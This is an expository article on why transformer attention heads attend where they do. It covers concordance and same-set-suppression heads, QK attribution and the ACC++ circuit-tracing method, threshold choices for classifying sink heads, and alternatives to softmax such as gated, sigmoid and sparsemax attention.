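A head can also attend to another token because that token doesn't fit with the current one. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". Two groups of heads check the pair directly, with the color in the query and "banana" in the key. Concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" if the two fit, and discordance heads do so if they don't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the color of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

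To test this, Kamath and colleagues left the word "yellow" in the prompt but strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more, which changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also flip an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model accepts an answer only after several checks succeed, but can reject one because of a single clear mismatch.

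The same heads also check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5". If the question has 6 instead of 5, the discordance heads attend more to "6". The query contains a feature for numbers that increase in steps of five, which matches "5" but not "6".

The eigenvalues of the QK matrix tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. This is compatible with the even split described earlier, because that split counts the positive and negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part, and the eigenvalues of the full matrix can still tend toward either sign. Both sets of eigenvalues have the same sum. If that sum is also positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, the expected self-score of a vector in a random direction has the same sign as the sum.

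Low self-scores would suit a discordance head, which has to attend to something unlike the current token. In a concordance head, a high self-score would raise the attention threshold for "banana", which the score from the match between color and fruit would have to exceed. Real token vectors aren't random, so we would need to measure the self-scores at "yellow" and "red" to know whether either effect matters.

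### A head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues studied a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that mostly attends between places, people and teams. They call its behavior same-set suppression. L1H5 does nearly the reverse, favoring members of the current word's category. The Haiku head attends from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

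A systematic test used 185 sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted each group's mean. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have an average similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the relation. The foreign city therefore gets the most attention because the competing tokens have low scores, not because it matches the country in any particular way.

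An example from the head's ordinary data is harder to interpret. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head attends from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and writes features for Zambia at the position of "a". The key at "a" therefore represents Zambia, much as the key in an induction head represents the previous token. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the capital of Zambia, it fell to 0.10.

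Across the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The threshold formula converts these weights into leads over the log-sum-exp of all competing scores.

| Word at the query position | Weight on "a" | Lead over the competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| Median of 51 other countries | 0.27 | −0.99 |
| Zambia | 0.08 | −2.44 |

The lead is 4.3 lower for Zambia than for Ivory Coast, but it is also 2.9 lower for the median country, where there is no match with Zambia. So about two thirds of the drop to Zambia comes from losing something specific to Ivory Coast in this text, and about a third comes from the match with Zambia. Same-set suppression predicts the direction of the change but doesn't explain why Ivory Coast scored so high.

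Luger and colleagues warn that the rule covers only part of what the head does. Many of the head's examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit the rule. Some aren't about places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out.

Another head in the same model shows how hard it is to state such a rule exactly, even for a simple behavior. The head connects the parts of long words and links line breaks to earlier ones. When the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head also attends from the second part to the first. The attention patterns and the features behind them suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

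## How can we explain why a head attended where it did?

Kamath and colleagues used a method they call QK attribution to find the features behind the "Aunt Sally" example and the concordance heads. The method splits one attention score into a list of terms, each with a readable label.

### Splitting a score into products of features

The method starts with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. For the vector x(i), the result is

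x(i) = f(1, i) D(1) + f(2, i) D(2) + … + b + e(i)

Here D(m) is the direction of feature m and f(m, i) is its strength at position i, which is zero for most features. The bias b is the same everywhere, and the error e(i) is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Substituting this sum for both vectors in the score and multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features,

f(m, i) f(n, j) D(m)ᵀ W_QK D(n) / √d

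along with terms that involve the bias or the error. All the terms together add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and look at the largest.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answered "B". In the heads responsible, a "correct answer" feature in the key at option B matched a query feature for multiple-choice questions. It also matched the query's bias, which suggests that these heads attend more to correct answers in any text. The researchers then weakened the feature at option B and strengthened it at A or C, and took the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation. They couldn't trace how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

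Testing such an explanation often requires editing many heads at once. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads took over when an edited head stopped attending to "Sally". When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, they got the same effect by editing fewer than half as many heads. So if editing a single head changes nothing, that is weak evidence against an explanation.

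QK attribution also has a more basic limit: it explains a position's score, but the attention weight depends on the scores of the other positions too. Kamath and colleagues note that this applies to any softmax head. Their method lists the terms in every position's score, including negative ones, so the information about the other positions is available. But they have no automatic way to find the terms that kept attention away from those positions, and look for them by hand.

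### A large term that changes no weight

Suppose a token can attend to BOS, to one earlier candidate and to itself, and that four terms make up the scores.

| Term | BOS | Candidate | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Name match | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Preceding-word match | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| BOS feature | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Weight | 0.254 | 0.690 | 0.057 |

The general feature is the only term that had no influence on where the head attended, because it adds 3 to every position's score. Without it, the scores would be 2, 3 and 0.5, and the weights would be exactly the same. But it comes first in the candidate's list and makes up half of the candidate's score, so someone who read only that list would name it as the main reason the head attended there.

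Pairing a query feature with the bias b in the key easily produces terms like this, because the result is the same number at every position if the model neither rescales its vectors nor rotates its keys. Most current models do both, so in those models such terms differ between positions and cancel only partly. Pairing the query's bias with the "correct answer" feature, however, raises the scores of only the positions that have this feature, so it can change the weights.

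### Naming the rival

The remedy is to explain the difference between two scores. For the chosen position j and a rival k, each pair of features contributes

f(m, i) [f(n, j) − f(n, k)] D(m)ᵀ W_QK D(n) / √d

and anything that adds the same amount to both positions drops out. The total is the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights. In the example, the two possible rivals give different explanations.

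| Term | Candidate minus BOS | Candidate minus itself |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | 0 | 0 |
| Name match | 2 | 0.5 |
| Preceding-word match | 1 | 2 |
| BOS feature | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2.5 |

The name match is the main reason the candidate scores higher than BOS. It adds little to the candidate's lead over the current token, which is also a name, and most of that lead comes from the preceding word. Both columns are correct. The first explains why the head attended to the candidate instead of defaulting to BOS, and the second explains why it attended to the candidate instead of the current token. An explanation such as "the head attended to the candidate because it is a name" is incomplete until it states which token the candidate is being compared with.

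In some examples the rivals are obvious, such as options A and C in the multiple-choice question. Otherwise, a reasonable default is the position with the next-highest weight, because positions with almost no weight would have received little attention even if the chosen position had scored slightly lower. If two rivals have similar weights, as a sink and the current token might, a study should report both differences.

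When a candidate token's main alternative is the sink, the sink's score also needs explaining. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a study of three layers of GPT-2 small, describes a query feature that is active on a large share of tokens. One of the key features it pairs with most strongly is active only on BOS. A head may therefore attend to BOS partly because earlier layers wrote a signal to do so into the current token's representation, in addition to any fixed preference from the biases. A candidate with the same score in two contexts could then score below the sink in one and above it in the other.

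That study avoids the problem of irrelevant terms differently. It trained its features to reproduce the attention weights instead of the queries and keys, because many score differences are between positions that get almost no attention. Each layer has about 69 million possible combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head, and between 25,000 and 51,000 of them were enough to reproduce the weights closely. The strongest feature pair for names was the same in L10H0, which copies names, and L10H7, which suppresses them, so even a good explanation of where a head attends does not reveal what it writes.

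### The average position as a rival

Tracing a whole circuit means explaining hundreds of attention weights, and choosing a comparison position by hand for each would be slow. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) instead compared the position the head attended to with the average of all the others. Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for a small set of signals from earlier components without which the head would not have attended to that position.

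*Why do attention heads attend where they do?* defines the relative attention of the chosen position as its score minus the average score of the others. Relative attention is linear, so every signal has a definite share of it, and a signal that raises all scores equally has a share of zero. If a position gets more than 1/n of the attention among n positions, its relative attention must be positive, because the exponential of its score then exceeds the average exponential of the other scores, which is never below the exponential of their average.

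But a single strong competitor barely changes an average over many positions. Suppose a candidate scores 6, a sink scores 8 and 98 other positions score 0. The candidate's relative attention is 5.92, although its attention weight is 12 percent and the sink's is 86 percent. A signal that adds 1 to the sink's score lowers the candidate's relative attention by 0.01, but cuts the candidate's attention weight from 12 to 5 percent.

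### Tracing a weight with ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) revised the method to work with the attention weights themselves. The new version, ACC++, uses four steps to explain why a head attends from position i to position j.

1. It decomposes the QK matrix into pairs of directions, W_QK = σ(1) u(1) w(1)ᵀ + σ(2) u(2) w(2)ᵀ + …, where the singular vectors u(k) apply to the query side and w(k) to the key side, and σ(k) is the strength of the pair.
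2. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier heads, feed-forward layers and embeddings, and projects each output onto each direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, there are more than 9,000 of them.
3. It calculates how much each candidate signal contributed to the attention weight.
4. It removes the signals one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, and recomputes the weight after each removal. It stops once the weight is below a cutoff τ, and the removed signals are the explanation.

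ACC++ does this separately for the query and the keys. In the key search, it removes a signal from every position the token can attend to, so the scores of competing positions change too. The current token has both a query and a key, and each search changes only one of them.

To trace a circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the model's answer, explains their attention, and then repeats this for the heads that sent the signals. This needs only one run of the model. But when a signal comes from a feed-forward layer, ACC++ doesn't trace it back to the inputs that made the layer produce it.

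The first step assumes that singular vectors correspond to something the model uses. Some evidence comes from the same circuit for choosing between two names. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) looked for the heads that send signals to the name mover L9H9. When the search used singular vectors, L8H6, L7H3 and L7H9 stood out, all of which Wang and colleagues had linked to the name movers. Without singular vectors, many earlier heads scored high and the known connections were not visible. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) confirmed the alignment in a model whose features they could observe directly, and showed theoretically that it should be expected under a range of conditions. The evidence for large models is indirect.

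### How integrated gradients account for competition

The third step uses integrated gradients, a general technique for dividing the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs. Let g(j) be what a signal adds to the score of position j. ACC++ multiplies all the scores in the row by a number t, raises t from 0 to 1, and calls the resulting softmax weights p(t, j). The signal's contribution to the weight of the chosen position j* is

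∫₀¹ p(t, j*) [g(j*) − Σ g(j) p(t, j)] dt

where the sum runs over all visible positions. The bracket compares what the signal adds at the chosen position with what it adds on average, weighted by attention. At t = 0 all the weights are equal, so the comparison is with the plain average, as in the older method. As t rises, the strongest competitors count for more. If a signal adds the same amount everywhere, the bracket is zero throughout.

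If we treat the four terms in the earlier example as signals, the general feature contributes 0, the name match 0.36, the preceding word 0.32 and the BOS feature −0.32. These add up to 0.36, which is the candidate's weight of 0.69 minus the 1/3 it would have had if attention were spread evenly.

With a cutoff of 0.5, ACC++ would remove the name match first. The candidate's weight falls to 0.26 and the search stops, so the explanation contains only the name match. But removing only the preceding-word match would have lowered the weight to 0.38, which is also below the cutoff. A signal missing from an ACC++ circuit may therefore still have played a part. ACC++ also keeps the contributions fixed during the search, so the set it removes may not be the smallest that would bring the weight below the cutoff. Finding the smallest set is hard, and Franco and colleagues present their procedure as an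 efficient substitute.

### Smaller circuits and readable signals

On the task of choosing between two names, ACC++ produced much smaller circuits than ACC. The table gives averages per prompt.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

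A smaller circuit is easier to study but not necessarily more accurate. Removing the signals breaks each attention decision, but this doesn't independently confirm the circuit, because the search continues until it happens. Better evidence is that removing or strengthening the signals substantially changed the models' performance on the name task, while random signals had a much weaker effect. The interventions barely changed the residual vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the vectors before and after. The circuits ACC++ found also matched those from earlier studies about as well as ACC's did.

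To test whether the signals mean anything to a reader, Franco and colleagues collected the 40 text excerpts where the signal was strongest, for each signal, and had a language model describe what they had in common. A second model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of these excerpts and 20 random ones. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted the strong excerpts significantly more often than the random ones. This was true of 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B.

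The standard is lenient, because a vague description can pass it. In Gemma, the judge's median accuracy was 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. The median precision and recall imply that the judge accepted roughly four fifths of the strong excerpts but also more than half of the random ones. In GPT-2 small, the median accuracy was 70 percent, compared with 76 percent for sparse autoencoder features in earlier work. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive, not conclusive.

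Because ACC++ traces each prompt separately, it can show differences that an average circuit would hide. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

The name mover L9H9 is in both of GPT-2's circuits but receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as meaning the second item in a parallel pair. L8H6 writes the same signal at "to", and L9H9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two match. Franco and colleagues say that L8H6 suppresses "Jack" in this way, but a better match at "Kelly" would lower the attention weight on "Jack" even if the score for "Jack" stayed the same. When the recipient comes first, "second item" can't identify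 the name, and the circuit relies on more general signals about parallel structure. For these two circuits, a stronger language model wrote the descriptions and another helped select the most important paths, so the account is less systematic than the grouping.

### Choosing τ

The cutoff τ decides when ACC++ considers an attention decision broken, and it depends on the position of the attending token. Franco and colleagues multiplied every weight by the number of visible positions i, which gives 1 for even attention at any position, and plotted the distribution. In all their models, the curve bent between 1.5 and 2.5, where the many nearly even weights gave way to a small number of much larger ones. They set

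τ = c / i, with c between 1.5 and 2.5

and used c = 2.5 for the English name task and 1.5 for a version in four languages. A lower c gives larger circuits. They describe the rule as a heuristic and leave a principled one to future work.

With c = 2.5, the cutoff at position 10 is 0.25. At position 2, the cutoff is 1.25, which is above any possible attention weight, so ACC++ can't trace attention from the first two positions. At position 1,000, the cutoff is 0.0025, and as many as 399 positions could exceed it at once.

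The threshold formula shows the effect of this scaling. The table gives the lead a position needs to reach a fixed weight of 0.4 and to reach a weight of 2.5/i when its competitors all have the same score.

| Position of the attending token | Lead for a weight of 0.4 | Lead for a weight of 2.5/i |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 4.19 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 6.50 | 0.92 |

The scaled cutoff requires almost the same lead at every position, while the fixed cutoff becomes much stricter as the text gets longer. A weight of 0.4 is four times the uniform attention weight at position 10 and 400 times the uniform weight at position 1,000.

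The two kinds of cutoff suit different questions. A scaled cutoff identifies positions that receive more attention than the rest. But a position with 0.3 percent of the attention contributes little to the head's output unless its value vector is very long, even if other positions receive far less. Testing whether a head is idle requires a cutoff at a fixed share of attention, because the test depends on how much of the head's output can come from other tokens.

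### Cutoffs for labelling heads

Studies that sort heads into types generally use fixed thresholds for the share of attention. Súkeník and colleagues, for example, call a head a sink head if at least 40 percent of its attention goes to BOS. A head that puts half its attention on BOS meets that threshold but would not meet one of 60 percent. The labels can also overlap when the threshold is below 50 percent. A head with 45 percent of its attention on BOS and 45 percent on the current token is both a sink head and a diagonal head at a threshold of 40 percent, and neither at 60 percent.

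The choice of cutoff can change how many of a model's heads count as sink heads. Gu and colleagues counted 99 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B with a cutoff of 0.3, whereas Barbero and colleagues counted 46 percent in Llama 3.1 8B with a cutoff of 0.8. The models and texts were not identical, so the cutoff may not explain the whole gap, but the two percentages can't be compared directly.

Averaging over tokens also hides whether a head switches between idle and active. A head that puts 90 percent of its attention on BOS from a third of the tokens, and none from the rest, switches between the two and averages 30 percent. A head that puts 30 percent on BOS from every token has the same average, but it always puts 70 percent of its attention on other tokens.

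Short prompts also distort the averages, because early tokens can attend to only a few positions. In a nine-token prompt, a head that spreads its attention evenly puts an average of 31 percent of it on the first position and 31 percent on the current token. At a cutoff of 0.3, it would count as both a sink head and a diagonal head. In a text of 1,000 tokens, both averages are below 1 percent.

A study that counts types of heads should therefore state the cutoff, the length of the texts, and whether it averages over tokens before applying the cutoff. It should also give the value that evenly spread attention would produce under the same conditions. Plotting the share of heads above every possible cutoff takes little extra work, since the weights are already available, and it lets readers apply their own cutoff. If there is only room for a few numbers, counts at 40, 60 and 80 percent would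 show whether a conclusion depends on the cutoff. A claim about a single head is clearer if it gives both the weight and the margin over another specific token.

The equivalent check for traced circuits is to repeat the trace with several values of c. A connection that appears at c = 1.5 but not at c = 2.5 may be real, but whether the published circuit includes it depends on which value the analyst chose.

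## Can a model do without the softmax competition?

Forbidding a token to attend to itself removes one competitor, but the remaining weights still sum to one. They also sum to one under length-dependent scaling, such as Nakanishi's. Other designs relax this constraint by adding a competitor that contributes nothing to the head's output, by shrinking that output afterwards, or by replacing softmax with another function. Su and colleagues date systematic work on removing attention sinks to 2025, after earlier studies had mostly used sinks or tried to explain them.

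### A competitor that writes nothing

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed adding one to the softmax denominator:

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [1 + exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, i)]

Since e⁰ = 1, this is ordinary softmax with an extra position that has a score of 0 and a value of zero. The ratios between the tokens' weights stay the same, but the weights sum to σ(L(i)), where σ is the logistic function and L(i) is the log-sum-exp of all the scores in the row, including the self-score. The total is one half when L(i) is 0 and approaches zero as all the scores fall. The head therefore has a fixed threshold at a score of 0.

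OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a learned threshold instead. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), each head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets it give no attention to any token. In the notation of *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), exp(b) replaces Miller's 1, where b is the learned bias, and the weights add up to σ(L(i) − b). An ordinary sink whose value vector is zero gives the same formula, with the first token's score in place of b.

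In the earlier example with a sink score of 8, the 201 other positions all scored 0 and shared 6 percent of the attention. A learned b of 8 gives the same result. With Miller's fixed threshold, those 201 positions would get 99.5 percent, and the head would have to lower all their scores by 8 to reduce their share to 6 percent.

Lowering all the scores by the same amount changes nothing in ordinary softmax, but it has an effect here because the extra competitor's score stays at 0. For the same reason, a learned bias on the keys would give each query its own threshold. The score of the extra key that Gu and colleagues trained can also depend on the query, whereas the gpt-oss bias is the same for every token. Using a fixed bias may not limit the model much, since the scores of ordinary sinks hardly depend on the query either.

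The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so only 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters are these learned biases. Its layers alternate between full attention and a window of 128 tokens. In the windowed layers, most tokens in a long text can't attend to the first token and so can't use it as a sink, but every token can use the learned bias. OpenAI does not give this as a reason for the bias, and its one-sentence description doesn't compare the bias with ordinary softmax.

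Miller offered no experiments either, but predicted that the change would get rid of the extreme activations that make language models hard to compress. Findings from the gpt-oss models partly support this. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found neither attention sinks on real tokens nor massive activations in gpt-oss. But a few fixed entries of the residual stream were still unusually large for most tokens, so the extra competitor doesn't remove every kind of outlier.

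With either version, a higher self-score still takes weight from the other tokens, but it now also takes some from the extra competitor. A token can also attend to almost nothing, even the first token, which under ordinary softmax always puts all its weight on itself. With b = 8 and a self-score of 0, the first token's weight on itself is 0.0003.

### A gate after attention

In Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, the softmax stays as it is and a gate multiplies the head's weighted sum r(i) before the output matrix:

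r′(i) = σ(W_G x(i)) ⊙ r(i)

Here W_G is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies each entry of r(i) by its own gate value between 0 and 1. A smaller version multiplies the whole head output by a single number g(i).

The gate comes after the softmax, so the self-score still competes with the other scores. Each token's attention weights still sum to 1, but the gate can reduce the head's output to almost nothing. If a head attends to the token itself, the gate can also shrink the update W_OV x(i), which turns the soft switch of diagonal attention into a hard one. Attention weights alone are therefore a poor measure of a head's effect in a gated model, since a weight of 0.9 with a gate of 0.01 hardly affects the output.

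Fu and colleagues point out that an ordinary sink acts as an implicit gate of the same form. However, the sink's gate depends on the row's scores, while the explicit gate depends only on x(i), which doesn't contain the result of the head's own search. The gate of an induction head, for example, cannot depend on whether the current token occurred earlier unless a previous layer has written that information into x(i).

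Qiu and colleagues compared gates in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token. The model had 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, and they trained it on 400 billion tokens. The table shows the mean gate value, the average share of attention on the first token, and perplexity.

| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
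|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One value per entry of the head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The best gate cut attention to the first token to about a tenth of its former level, and in one layer from 83 to 4 percent. The last row shows that a gate must be able to close to remove the sink. If it can only halve the output, an idle head still has to put its attention somewhere harmless, so the sink remains.

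Perplexity gains don't closely track reductions in the sink. A gate shared by all heads leaves 30 percent of the attention on the first token, yet it gives 85 percent of the best gate's improvement. Qiu and colleagues also tried rescaling each head's output to a standard size without a gate. Rescaling would undo any shrinking by a sink, but it lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the best gate's improvement. They attribute much of the benefit to a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, which would otherwise merge into one low-rank matrix. Better predictions from a gated model are therefore weak evidence that its sinks did harm.

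Extra parameters don't explain the result. The best gate adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for more heads only reduced perplexity to 5.953. A gate with one value per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and achieves most of the gain.

Gates also made training more stable. In 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. In longer runs of a trillion tokens, the ungated model failed to train at the higher rate, while the gated model got its best result at that rate.

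The 2026 paper by Qiu and colleagues suggests a reason. In a model with 2 billion parameters, they capped the large activations in the residual stream. A cap of 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. With a gate, the model trained even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by 0.003. An ungated model seems to need extreme values to control the size of its attention output, so suppressing them without a substitute harms the model.

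### Longer contexts

Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, trained them further on 32,000-token texts, and then used YaRN to extend their context length to 128,000 tokens. They tested the models on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks for long texts. They do not give the model size with these results.

| Text length | Extended with YaRN | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
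| 4,000 | No | 88.9 | 90.6 |
| 32,000 | No | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 4,000 | Yes | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | Yes | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 128,000 | Yes | 31.7 | 58.8 |

The large gap appears only after the extension with YaRN. Before the extension, the gate makes almost no difference at 32,000 tokens, so the sink does little harm at lengths the model has trained on.

YaRN itself, rather than the length of the text, must cause most of this gap. The ungated model loses 42 points at 32,000 tokens, where the number of positions hasn't changed, and only 6 more at 128,000. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens does add 1.39 to the log-sum-exp of equal scores, which opens a sink's implicit gate further. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks cannot adjust when YaRN changes the rotary embedding without retraining, whereas a gate doesn't depend on the scores.

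It is unknown whether this advantage lasts to a million tokens. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) trained models of about a million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on only up to 768. The gate lowered attention to the first token from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, but three runs of the ungated model alone ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 percent. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model, so the gates had not learned to close. Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive and say the question in their title is still open.

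### Scoring each position separately

In softmax, the log-sum-exp of the competitors' scores sets a position's threshold. Sigmoid attention replaces it with a number that does not depend on the other scores:

a(i, j) = σ(s(i, j) − ln n)

where n is the number of positions. Without the ln n, each position with a score of 0 would get a weight of 0.5, so 4,096 of them would have a total weight of 2,048. With it, each gets about 1/n and the total stays close to one. This matters most at the start of training, when all scores are near zero. The 2026 paper by Qiu and colleagues cites earlier work by Ramapuram and colleagues in which large initial outputs made sigmoid attention unstable.

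A position now gets a weight of one half at a score of ln n, regardless of the scores at other positions. The threshold still rises with the length of the text, but a high score at another position no longer raises it. The self-score determines how much of the token's own value the head adds, without reducing the weights of other positions. If that amount is large, the context can still become a smaller part of the head's output.

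Sigmoid weights never reach zero, but their total can be very small. If 1,000 positions all score −3, each weight is about 0.00005 and the total is 0.05. A head can therefore stay nearly idle without a sink, which is consistent with the near absence of sinks in Gu and colleagues' sigmoid model.

ReLU attention can switch off completely. One version is

a(i, j) = max[0, s(i, j)] / n

so every position with a score of zero or less gets no weight, and a token attends to nothing if all its scores are negative. This is how Ran-Milo's ReLU head solved the trigger task without a sink. The threshold for getting any weight is 0 at every length, although the weight above it shrinks as n grows. The self-score again takes nothing from the others. An exact zero has a drawback in training, because small changes to a negative score have no effect on the output, so the loss gives no signal through that score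 for raising it again.

### Sparsemax

Sparsemax also gives some positions exactly zero weight, but it keeps the sum at one:

a(i, j) = max[0, s(i, j) − t(i)]

The cutoff t(i) is the number that makes the weights in the row sum to one. It equals (S − 1)/k, where k is the number of scores in the row above t(i) and S is the sum of those scores.

Suppose a token's scores are 2 for a candidate, 1.5 for itself and 0 for one other position. With k = 1 the cutoff would be 1, but the self-score also exceeds that, so k = 1 doesn't work. With k = 2 the cutoff is (2 + 1.5 − 1) / 2 = 1.25, and only the first two scores exceed it. The weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078.

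A self-score above the cutoff takes weight from the other positions. If the candidate scores 2, raising the self-score from 1.5 to 2 would move the cutoff to 1.5 and split the attention equally between the token and the candidate. A self-score below the cutoff has no influence. With the same candidate score, self-scores of 0.9 and −50 give the same result, because a position that leads every other by at least 1 receives all the attention.

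Irrelevant positions therefore don't add up as they do under softmax. In the earlier example with a self-score of 3 and 98 other positions at 0, the candidate needed a score of 4.77 to get half the attention. With sparsemax, it gets half with a score of 3 and all of it with a score of 4. The result would be the same with 100,000 other positions at 0. But sparsemax weights must still sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing, and a sink is still useful when the head is idle.

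The next table shows the weights each design produces from the scores 2, 1.5 and 0. For the gate, these are the softmax weights multiplied by the gate value. The last column gives the candidate's weight after the self-score drops to −10.

| Design | Candidate | Itself | Other | Total | Candidate with self-score at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | 1 | 0.881 |
| One added to the denominator | 0.533 | 0.323 | 0.072 | 0.928 | 0.787 |
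| Learned sink, b = 3 | 0.224 | 0.136 | 0.030 | 0.391 | 0.259 |
| Gate of 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.088 |
| Sigmoid with −ln 3 | 0.711 | 0.599 | 0.250 | 1.560 | 0.711 |
| ReLU divided by 3 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.167 | 0.667 |
| Sparsemax | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only sigmoid and ReLU attention make the candidate's weight independent of the self-score.

### Linear attention and released models

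Linear attention also has no competition within a row, and its main purpose is to save memory. Instead of storing every key and value, a layer adds each new token's key and value to a state of fixed size, from which later queries read. In its simplest form, the output is

[q(i) · k(1)] v(1) + [q(i) · k(2)] v(2) + … + [q(i) · k(i)] v(i)

Without the softmax, each raw dot product is itself the weight. Weights can be negative and need not sum to a fixed value, and a larger self-score doesn't reduce the other tokens' weights. Many versions let older contributions fade, which favors the current token. Tokens still interfere with one another, because keys in the same state overlap and a query partly retrieves all of them.

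In the 2026 comparison by Qiu and colleagues, a linear-attention model with 2 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.933 after 120 billion tokens, compared with 1.964 for softmax attention and 1.957 for softmax attention with a gate. The best models used one softmax layer for every three linear ones and reached 1.926 without a gate and 1.921 with one. At this scale, a model can do without softmax in most of its layers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the competition, because the linear layers differ from softmax attention in other ways. A low average loss also doesn't guarantee good retrieval from long texts.

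Kimi K3 uses a similar mixture at a much larger scale. Rizwan and colleagues report that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, of which 69 use linear attention and 24 use gated softmax attention. Their own small imitations of this design failed at retrieval, scoring 6 percent when random guessing would score 8.3 percent. They blame this on leaving out a step that Kimi K3 uses to remove outdated content from the state, so the failure is weak evidence about Kimi K3 itself.

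Other released models keep softmax and give heads another way to stay idle. Qwen3-Next has gates, and Fu and colleagues' overview also lists Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as gated models. The overview groups DeepSeek-V4 with gpt-oss as models with learned sinks.

### Where removing sinks did not help

Removing the sink does not make idle heads active. Fu and colleagues measured how open each head's gate was on average in Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next-80B, using the sink's implicit gate for the first two. In all three models, some heads were consistently open and many others were almost closed. They then added a training penalty that spreads the work more evenly across heads, and report better performance with ordinary, sink and gated attention.

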